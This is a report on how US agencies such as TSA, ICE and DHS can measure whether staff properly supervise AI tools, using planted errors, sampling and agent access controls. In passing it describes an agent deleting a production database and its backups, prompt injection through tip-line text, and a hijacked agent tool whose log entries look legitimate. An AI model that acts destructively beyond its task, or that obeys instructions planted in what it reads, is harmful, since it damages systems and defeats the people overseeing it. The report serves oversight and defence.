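Agencies often record whether staff took a course, which is much easier than finding out whether it worked. After covert tests by the inspector general in 2015, TSA put about 98% of its screeners through an eight-hour course on threats and the limits of checkpoint equipment. At the time, TSA used satisfaction surveys to evaluate a few priority courses and tested knowledge in some others, but according to GAO, it did not yet measure how training affected the agency's results. A screener could enjoy the course and pass the test but still dismiss correct alarms as before.

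### Why the override rate says little

Managers who want to know whether officers judge independently often look first at how often the officers disagree with the software. Suppose the software gives 1,000 answers of "same" or "different", 50 of them wrong, and three officers each review all 1,000.

| | Officer A | Officer B | Officer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers overridden | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 40 of 50 (80%) | 2 of 50 (4%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |
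| Right answers kept | 940 of 950 (98.9%) | 902 of 950 (94.9%) | 950 of 950 (100%) |
| Final accuracy | 98.0% | 90.4% | 95.0% |

Officers A and B both override 5% of the AI system's answers. A's overrides cut the number of errors from 50 to 20, while B's raise it to 96. Officer C approves every answer, so all 50 errors remain, but C is still much more accurate than B. An agency that required a minimum override rate to prevent rubber-stamping could therefore cause some officers like C to start overriding correct answers, as B does.

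The second and third rows of the table are better measures of supervision. An agency needs both because an operator could correct all 50 wrong answers by rejecting every answer, or keep all 950 right ones by accepting every answer.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also recommends auditing a sample of agreements. In the example, a random sample of 100 agreements would contain about one error for Officer A and about five for Officer B. The audit works only if the auditor can reliably establish the truth, such as from a second document or a fingerprint.

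Even the two better measures don't show how an officer arrived at the final answer. An officer who keeps a right answer may have followed the software or reached the same conclusion alone. If officers record their own answer first, an agency can calculate two measures of appropriate reliance:

- Relative AI reliance covers cases where the officer was wrong at first and the software was right. It is the share in which the officer switched to the software's answer.
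- Relative self-reliance covers cases where the officer was right at first and the software was wrong. It is the share in which the officer kept the right answer.

In the drone intrusion study by Nguyen and colleagues, relative self-reliance was 46 percentage points lower with the chat than without an explanation, while relative AI reliance was only 13 points higher (48% versus 35%).

These measures need a lot of data. Suppose an officer is right 90% of the time without help and the software is wrong once in 1,000 cases. If their errors are independent, 10,000 cases would include only about nine in which the officer was right and the software wrong, and the agency would need to recognise those cases.

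### Planting the software's mistakes

An agency that can't wait for enough real errors can plant some. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts this kind of test with a checklist. The test can show whether an overseer detects and overrides wrong outputs, whereas a checklist can confirm that the overseer has received training and has a stop button.

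Ordinary TIP doesn't do this, because it changes the bag and not the software's answer. An airport could test supervision by leaving the frame off a fake gun that the software would normally mark, or by putting a frame around a shoe while a fake knife lies elsewhere in the bag. For face matching, an agency could show the word "match" beside photographs of two similar-looking strangers.

An airport could probably run the baggage tests on live images, as it does with TIP. The face test is more dangerous, because a planted match must never be attached to a real traveller. It belongs in a separate queue of test cases or in an exercise with role players. In either setting, the system has to withdraw each planted case before anyone acts on it.

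The planted errors should resemble the software's own. If testers reverse answers at random, some errors will be absurd, and officers will catch them more easily than the lookalikes that cause real wrongful matches. The test also needs outputs known to be correct, or an officer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgement in science, calls for keeping a verified reference copy, introducing one known error, and comparing neutral instructions with an explicit request to look for errors. This comparison helps separate two causes of failure in supervision. If officers catch 16 of 20 planted errors when told to look but only 8 of 20 in normal work, they can see the errors but don't usually search for them, which suggests a problem with workload, the display or the rules. If they catch 8 of 20 in both conditions, they may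 lack skill, or the photographs may not show enough.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds a third possible cause. Error detection depends on how well the available interventions work, as well as on how detectable the errors are and how capable the overseer is. A test should therefore require officers to hold the bag or refer the traveller using the normal controls, because ticking "wrong" on a form would not reveal that a button takes too long to find.

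An officer who catches 16 of 20 planted errors scores 80%, but the officer's true detection rate may be higher or lower. Evaluators usually express this uncertainty as a 95% interval. An officer whose true rate was at the lower end of the interval would catch 16 or more of the 20 errors only 2.5% of the time, and one whose true rate was at the upper end would catch 16 or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

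| Planted errors caught | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 80% | about 56% to 94% |
| 160 of 200 | 80% | about 74% to 85% |

With 20 errors in the test, the officer's true rate could be anywhere from little more than half to nearly all. If 50 officers who all had a true rate of 80% took this test, three or four would probably catch 19 or 20 errors, and one or two would catch 12 or fewer. A manager who promoted the first group and retrained the second would be responding to luck. The retrained officers would probably do better next time, so the training would look successful even if it had no effect.

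A test with 200 planted errors is long enough to judge a team or a large change in training. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement from catching 80% of errors to catching 90%, an agency needs about 200 planted errors before the training and another 200 after it. If each officer handles 400 cases per shift and one case in 200 contains a planted error, ten officers will see 200 planted errors between them in ten shifts.

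The interval is valid only if the 200 results are independent. Ten officers who all see the same 20 pictures also produce 200 results, but one unusually easy picture would affect ten of them. The agency should use different pictures as far as possible and spread them over quiet and busy hours, because a good score at five in the morning is weak evidence of how officers perform in the rush at half past seven.

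Planting errors may change the behaviour it is supposed to measure. If errors seem more common, officers may look harder, as the students in Becker and colleagues' study did for the planted letter. A test held in one announced week a year would then overstate how well officers supervise in the other 51. Planting a few errors all year round would avoid this and might keep officers more alert.

The agency also has to measure how well the machine and its operators perform together. GAO found that TSA had rated a type of body scanner without including its operators' ability to resolve alarms, although the scanner's effectiveness depended on both the technology and the operators. DHS agreed to measure the two together for the next generation of scanners.

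### The Risk Classification Assessment

Planted errors work because the agency knows the right answer, but a score that predicts a person's behaviour is harder to check. ICE's longest record of officers using such scores comes from the Risk Classification Assessment, which it has used since 2012 or 2013 to recommend whether to detain or release people facing deportation. The tool applied scoring rules to information about danger to the public and risk of flight, and could also recommend a bond amount and a level of monitoring.

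The DHS inspector general's report *U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Alternatives to Detention (Revised)* (2015) covered 228,095 decisions from July 2012 to December 2013. Officers overrode the tool in 21.9% of them, and it made no recommendation in another 18.4%. Its questions added 15 to 30 minutes to each interview. The inspector general concluded that the tool was not effective in determining whom to release or under what conditions.

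ICE replied that it had changed the scoring and that overrides had fallen to 7.6% between January and August 2014. But overrides fall whenever the recommendations move closer to what officers already do. DHS OIG similarly objected that ICE was measuring whether the tool matched decisions its officers would have made anyway.

There is evidence that the officers' preferences shaped the tool. *The Human Factor* (Koulish and Calvo, 2021) used records from 1.4 million assessments made between 2012 and 2016. It found that where officers dissented from low-risk and high-risk classifications at very different rates, later versions of the scoring tended to become more punitive. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020), the first publication of the scoring method, argues that political preferences shaped the method more than risk did.

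On June 5, 2017, ICE removed the option to recommend release from its risk assessment tool. The tool could then recommend only detention or referral to a supervisor, and it recommended detention in more than 90% of cases. Because the change was sudden, *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) could compare decisions just before and after it. Releases fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%.

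Before the change, officers overrode the tool's recommendations to release well over half the time, but almost never its recommendations to detain. A single override rate would have hidden this difference. After the change, officers disagreed with detention recommendations only slightly more often, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who wanted to release someone. Hausman's results suggest that ICE changed its detention policy by changing the software, but left a person formally in charge of every decision.

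The change led to a lawsuit in New York. According to The Intercept (2020), the plaintiffs alleged that ICE was using the tool as a rubber stamp, violating the constitutional guarantee of due process and a legal requirement for individual decisions. A representative of the Bronx Defenders, which provides legal defence, said people spent weeks or months in detention without learning the actual reason.

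In fiscal 2022 and 2023, ICE released 11,754 of the 339,478 people whom the tool recommended for detention, or about 3%, according to HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG*. Inspectors examined 266 of these releases and found that 190 (71%) lacked a sufficient justification. This is a failing because nobody can review a decision without knowing the reasons for it. But the sample included only releases against the tool's advice, so it doesn't measure how well officers justified following that advice in the other 328,000 or so cases.

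### The Hurricane Score

The Hurricane Score, which ICE used from 2019 and retired in 2026, rated people the agency was already monitoring outside detention on a scale of one to five. DHS said in its inventory that the score drew on observed patterns of absconding and helped officers review thousands of cases more consistently. According to the entry quoted by Hendrix, the score was one of many factors in deciding whether to change someone's case management or monitoring technology.

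*Automating Deportation* (2024), a report by the immigrant rights group Mijente, described a stronger role for the Hurricane Score and the Risk Classification Assessment, saying that they made decisions about release or the terms of electronic surveillance. Settling this disagreement would require knowing how often officers departed from a score and what they did instead.

It would still be difficult to tell whether the score was right. If someone with a score of five gets an ankle monitor and attends every appointment, the score may have been too high, or the monitor may have worked. If someone with a score of one gets less monitoring and absconds, the score may have been too low, or the reduced monitoring may have given them the opportunity.

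The monitoring programme's older records show how easily such data can mislead. ICE reported that the share of people leaving the programme because they had absconded fell from 10.8% in 2010 to 4.9% in 2012. But in 2011 it began ending monitoring for many compliant people before their cases were over, and it did not count those who absconded after their monitoring ended. People whom ICE no longer required to participate made up 42% of those leaving in 2010 and 65% in 2012. Excluding them, the absconding rate fell from 18.7% to 13.9%, a drop of about a quarter rather than more than half.

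These figures predate the Hurricane Score and don't show which records its developers used. But a model trained on records like these would have data only on who absconds during ICE monitoring, not on what happens afterwards.

Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, guessed in an interview with FedScoop that ICE had retired the tool because it did not help as intended. That is plausible, but the retirement alone doesn't show whether the predictions were poor, officers ignored them, or ICE no longer needed them.

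### Outcomes that detention hides

If a tool recommends detaining someone and the officer agrees, nobody will learn whether that person would have come to court if released.

Suppose a tool recommends detaining 1,000 people. Officers detain 970 and release 30, of whom three abscond. The officers presumably released the people who seemed safest, so the 10% rate among those released may not hold for the others. Far more than 10% of the others might have absconded if the officers chose well, or fewer if they chose badly. These figures alone therefore can't show whether the tool exaggerated the danger. The number who would have absconded if ICE had released all 1,000 could be anything from 3 to 973.

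The officers' decisions are equally hard to judge. An agency can count the released people who abscond, but not the detained people who would have appeared in court. An officer may therefore hear about every mistaken release but never about a mistaken detention. Even a conscientious officer would then learn to detain more people, and a tool trained on the same records could acquire the same bias.

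ICE argued that the Risk Classification Assessment was meant to make decisions consistent, transparent and in line with the agency's priorities, not to predict events such as a judge's later ruling. Override rates are relevant to consistency, but they aren't evidence that the people detained are those who would have absconded.

An agency can partly check supervision by planting errors in practice files, such as another person's conviction or a missed appointment that the person in fact attended. Because it knows which entries are false, it can measure whether officers catch a score based on them. It can also track what happens to people whom ICE wanted to detain but an immigration judge released. DHS OIG noted in 2015 that ICE did not evaluate how often judges offered bond to people ICE had decided not to release, or how often people absconded after the tool had recommended their release.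 Judges don't choose people at random either, so their releases would provide only part of the missing evidence.

Comparing officers can show a little more about what detained people would have done if released. Suppose a strict officer and a lenient one each receive 1,000 similar cases, assigned at random. The strict officer releases 50 people, of whom 5 abscond, and the lenient one releases 100, of whom 12 abscond. If the lenient officer releases everyone the strict one would, plus 50 more, then about 7 of those 50 abscond, or 14%. An agency could use that figure to decide whether detaining people in these borderline cases is worthwhile. It would still know nothing about the 900 people whom both officers would detain.

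## What changes when the machine writes, searches or acts?

An agency can test screeners with a fake gun because everyone agrees on the right answer. Summaries are harder to test, since two analysts who read the same letter may write different summaries that are both good. Checking a summary properly can also take as long as writing it. When a language model works as an agent, choosing and carrying out a series of steps by itself, a supervisor may also have to follow hundreds of small actions.

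### An accurate summary that misleads

Suppose someone writes to a tip line that a man sold pills from a garage at a particular address, and mentions near the end that he moved away in March. The software's summary reads "Drug sales reported from garage", followed by the address. Every word is accurate, but the summary omits the move, so an investigator who acts on it will visit the wrong household.

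Nothing in the summary points to the omission. A hurried colleague might have left a clue, such as a vague phrase or a misspelt street, but language models write just as smoothly when they lack the facts. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) attributes this partly to training. Developers typically train models to produce text like that which people rate highly, not to detect when they lack the information to answer a question.

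A summary saves the agency time only if nobody goes back and reads the full letter.

An agency can make summaries easier to score by deciding in advance which facts each one must contain. For a tip, these might be who did what, where and when, and how the tipster knows. A checker who lists those facts from the original tip before reading the summary can mark each as present, missing or wrong. The marks can then be counted something like hits and misses, but the check won't catch the omission of an unusual detail that nobody thought to list.

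### Four tools at DHS

ICE has used a language model on tips sent through its website since May 2025. According to DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, an entry in the January 2026 inventory, the analyst sees a short summary and a suggested category from a fixed list. The analyst can check both against the tip. But the summary is in English whatever language the tipster used, and a button translates the tipster's account of the violation. An analyst who can't read the original is therefore checking a machine-written summary against a machine translation.

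The suggested categories are supposed to help staff reach urgent tips sooner. If the software wrongly marks a tip as urgent, someone will read it soon and notice the mistake. But an urgent tip given an ordinary category waits, so a supervisor should sample most heavily from the tips in ordinary categories.

The output of ELITE, ICE's tool for finding addresses, is easier to check. According to DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, officers review the addresses it extracts from warrants and other records, then decide which leads to act on. An officer can open the warrant to see whether the house number is 14 or 41. But officers need a more recent record or their own observation to check whether the person still lives there, because a correctly copied six-year-old address can send them to a stranger's home.

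Officers may also misread the tool's "confidence score" for an address. Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight users of AI tools for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026). Some took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already double-checked. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* reported that ICE uses the tool's map to find places where many people it might detain could live. An officer can open one warrant but is unlikely to open several hundred before choosing a neighbourhood.

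ICE's live translation tool translates a person's answers for the officer during an immigration interview. An officer who doesn't speak the language can check a translation by asking for a date in two different ways, or by reading an answer back for the person to confirm. But the confirmation goes through the same software, which may make the same mistake in both directions. A recording would let an interpreter check a sample of interviews later, and let a lawyer check a disputed answer. These records matter more because DHS doesn't count translation as relying solely on AI.

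Less is public about the TSA's Answer Engine, a screening tool that went live on June 11, 2026. Nextgov's *TSA is looking at using AI to improve security screening processes* (2024) described an early proposal for a chat tool that would answer officers' questions about prohibited items and procedures. If Answer Engine grew out of that proposal, the officer sees a written answer and could check it against the rule, provided the answer links to it. The error officers would most likely miss is an omitted exception, such as an answer that gives the correct size limit for liquids but leaves out the exception for medicines.

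DHS rated the tool high-impact but marked an appeal process as "not applicable". Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected, telling FedScoop that the tool could lead to someone being detained or refused travel. A passenger in that position would at least need to know which rule the officer applied.

### A use-of-force report and a pile of résumés

In November 2025, Sara Ellis, a federal judge in Chicago, explained an order restricting immigration agents' use of force against protesters and journalists. In a footnote to *Opinion and Order*, Ellis (2025) noted that body camera footage showed at least one agent asking ChatGPT to compile a narrative for a report from a brief sentence and several images. She wrote that, to the extent that agents write use-of-force reports this way, the practice undermines their credibility and "may explain the inaccuracy of these reports".

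The footnote doesn't link any particular false statement to ChatGPT. Ellis also described errors that could have occurred without it. For example, a report described a crowd as "increasingly hostile", but video showed the crowd standing there when agents first used force. The plaintiffs voluntarily ended the case in January 2026, according to Law360's *Chicago Headline Club et al v. Noem et al*.

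Even a careful supervisor would struggle to check a report written like that. Courts judge force largely from the perspective of the officer at the scene. For that reason, the criminologist Ian Adams says in *ICE agents using AI ‘may explain the inaccuracy of these reports’* (Lauer, 2025) that a report needs the officer's own account of events and specific thoughts. A supervisor can check a tip summary against the original tip and a report against the footage, but the footage doesn't show what the officer thought.

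It would be safer for the officer to dictate an account first, let software tidy the wording, and keep the dictation. Lauer reports that Utah and California have adopted rules requiring labels on police reports or communications written with AI. Readers who see a label know to be careful, but they still don't have the officer's own account.

The second case involved sorting résumés. The Independent's *AI error pushed new ICE agents into the field without proper training* relays a January 2026 NBC News report based on two unnamed officials. In autumn 2025, ICE used an AI tool to find recruits with police experience, who needed four weeks of online training instead of eight weeks at an academy. The tool picked out everyone with "officer" in their résumé, including people who wrote that they hoped to become ICE officers. The officials didn't know how many recruits had received the wrong training.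 They said field offices gave extra training before sending anyone out, and that ICE had begun to review the résumés by hand.

It isn't clear whether this was the résumé tool that ICE listed in January 2026 and later retired. FedScoop noted that the listed tool used OpenAI's GPT-4 to score candidates and had started only that month.

This error should have been easy to catch. If half of the people in the short course were there by mistake, someone who read five of their résumés at random would have had a 97% chance of finding at least one such mistake.

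### How many summaries should someone check?

Rarer errors take much more work to find. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 summaries contain a serious error, and that a supervisor takes four minutes to compare a summary with its original and recognises every error. Checking a random 5% sample would take 200 minutes. Each faulty summary has a 95% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all ten are left out is about 0.95^10, or 60%. The supervisor would therefore find at least one error about 40% of the time.

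| Summaries checked | Chance of finding at least one error | Errors found on average | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (5%) | 40% | 0.5 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 100 (10%) | 65% | 1 | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| 200 (20%) | 89% | 2 | 13 hours 20 minutes |
| 260 (26%) | 95% | 2.6 | 17 hours 20 minutes |
| 1,000 (all) | 100% | 10 | 66 hours 40 minutes |

A checker who recognises only 70% of the errors would have about a 30% chance of finding one in the smallest sample. Finding no errors is also weak reassurance, because even with 55 serious errors among the 1,000 summaries, a sample of 50 would contain none of them roughly one time in 20.

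Small samples become more useful when an agency keeps taking them. If the error rate stays the same, four weekly samples of 50 have an 87% chance of including at least one error. But sampling mainly measures how good the summaries are. It corrects very few of them, so an agency that needs every summary to be right has to have someone read all the tips.

An agency can also concentrate its checks where errors are more likely. If 200 of the 1,000 tips are in languages other than English and account for six of the ten errors, spending all 50 checks there raises the chance of finding at least one error to about 83%. The supervisor would then learn nothing about the English tips, which is a reason to keep some checks random.

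### Do links to sources make people check?

Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) looks for tools whose outputs staff can trace to source documents, because the material may come out in court. According to FedScoop, HSI official Peter Hatch said in November 2026 that investigators must also disclose in their reports when they have used AI to build a case.

This gives investigators a strong reason to check, because a defence lawyer may later search the same document for mistakes. That reason is weaker for tips that staff set aside because of a bad summary, since those never reach a lawyer. Hatch also contrasted HSI with CBP and the Coast Guard, which have special authorities that don't require probable cause. Staff at those two agencies may have less reason to expect such scrutiny of their AI outputs.

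Links to sources help only if people open them, and most people don't. In a user study of several chat systems, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that rates of hovering over or clicking on references stayed below 25% on every system. ChatGPT's users were the most active, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. In a survey of 1,000 US users by Warren and colleagues, most said they verified answers at least some of the time. The two results are compatible, since someone who checks one answer in ten does verify "some of the time".

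Unopened links can even do harm by making people trust answers that the sources don't support. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations increased trust even when they were random. Trust was lower when people checked them, perhaps because they found problems or because distrustful people check more. In Warren and colleagues' experiment with 5,151 people, sources and confidence labels had only small effects on people's perceptions of the answers, and those effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right.

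Sources improved decisions in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) by making people rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones, whereas explanations increased reliance on both. How an agency presents the source matters too. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people vetted generated answers using the full document, a few retrieved passages, or a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. They worked faster with the passages than with the full document, at comparable quality. The model's explanation also sped them up, but they relied on it too much and became less accurate.

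An agency should therefore put the relevant passage beside each generated sentence, so that reviewers can check it without clicking. This helps them catch invented or distorted facts. It would not help the man who moved away in March, because the passage about the garage does support the summary. Someone has to read the whole letter to find omissions.

Analysts in a security operations centre have a similar choice between a model's account of an alert and the raw log. In the drone-intrusion experiment described earlier, chatting with a language model helped people accept right verdicts but not reject wrong ones. But those participants judged 20 test alerts rather than working a night shift with thousands. A study of working analysts would need to record whether they opened the log before acting and how often the log contradicted the model, because the number of alerts they closed would measure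 only their speed.

### Why approving every step becomes routine

Requiring a person to approve each step an agent takes may not prevent harmful ones. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps to gather records for an investigation, and one step in 1,000 is harmful. An analyst who gives each step five seconds spends about 17 minutes per task and sees 999 harmless steps for every harmful one. Under those conditions, people tend to miss rare targets and stop checking a machine that is usually right. The evidence comes from experiments with faces and X-ray images, but there's little reason to expect people to do better with computer commands.

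A harmful plan can consist of steps that each look harmless. Copying a file to a shared folder is ordinary, and so is emailing the folder's contents to a contractor. An analyst who sees the two requests 80 steps apart may approve both.

Officials disagree about how much human approval is realistic. In MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026), Ajay Phogat, a CBP adviser, said a human always has to be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas of the Agriculture Department doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He preferred to let AI agents work and report back, with restricted access and continuous monitoring.

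The two positions are compatible if people approve only the steps that matter. If two of the 200 steps are hard to undo, the analyst can spend the same 17 minutes on those two, which allows more than eight minutes for each.

Removing approval is dangerous, though. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes an agent at the software company PocketOS that encountered mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted a production database and its backups. The company's chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation.

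### What to supervise instead

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, co-wrote the Australian Signals Directorate's guide with the US National Security Agency and partners in Canada, New Zealand and Britain. The guide puts much of the supervision before and after the agent's work. It recommends giving each agent its own identity and only the access its task requires, preferably through credentials that expire when the job is done. The agent should stop and alert a person when it is uncertain. Designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.

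The last three rows of the table below follow the guide's own examples. The others apply its reasoning to investigations and network defence.

| Action | Consequence of a mistake | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Search case records | Small, if the data stays inside the agency | Read-only access to that case, and a log |
| Draft a report | Someone can correct the draft | Review before filing |
| Disconnect one computer | Staff can reconnect it within minutes | Act first, then alert an analyst |
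| Reset a critical system | Disruption that may be costly | Approval first |
| Send data outside the network | Nobody can call it back | Approval first |
| Delete logs | The evidence disappears | No access; a person decides on each request |

Logs let staff reconstruct what happened, but according to the guide, agents' logs are often huge and repetitive. The guide recommends looking first at high-risk incidents, including those where a safeguard blocked an agent or a person refused a request. A supervisor could also check a random sample of completed tasks, since an agent that does harm within its permissions triggers no refusal. Even a complete log can be misleading. In one of the guide's scenarios, an attacker takes over a tool used by a purchasing agent and approves payments in the agent's name, so the entries look legitimate.

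The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that advice would rule out agents for most case files and much of live network defence. The guide isn't binding, and agencies will probably go further, as CBP and the Agriculture Department already seem to expect. An agency that goes further should be able to identify the worst damage each agent could do with its permissions and show how it would reverse that damage.

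### Can one AI check another?

If people can't read everything, a second model could review it. The guide recommends several versions of this, including a second agent that checks new tasks against policy before the first agent starts them. It suggests approval by several agents for moderately risky actions, and by several agents and a person for high-stakes ones.

How much this helps depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. In the object-naming study described earlier, two machines shared more errors than a person and a machine did. Two language models trained on similar text may also misread the same slang.

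Suppose a second model checks the 1,000 summaries. Six of the ten serious errors are of a kind that both models tend to make. The checker catches 20% of those six and 90% of the other four, and it wrongly flags 5% of the good summaries. A person then has about 54 flagged summaries to read, of which about five contain a serious error. A person who instead read 50 summaries chosen at random would spend nearly as long and find half an error on average. On these invented figures, even an imperfect AI checker helps a person find about ten times as many serious errors in a similar amount of time.

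The other five errors are in the 946 summaries that the checker passed. Nobody will find them if the agency treats those summaries as verified, so staff still need to read a random sample.

The person also shouldn't see the checker's verdict before reviewing a summary, because people in *To Believe or Not To Believe* relied heavily on the model's explanations. An agency could mix the flagged summaries with randomly chosen ones and not tell the person which are which.

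A second model is a weaker safeguard against deliberate attack. Anyone can write to a tip line, and a tip could contain text meant as an instruction to the software, such as an order to mark the tip urgent. Security specialists call this prompt injection. A second model that reads the same tip may follow the same instruction. Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet Federal told MeriTalk that agencies can't expect a model to protect itself, and recommended placing controls outside it. For example, if the agent's account has no permission to delete records, the database will reject the command whatever either model has read.
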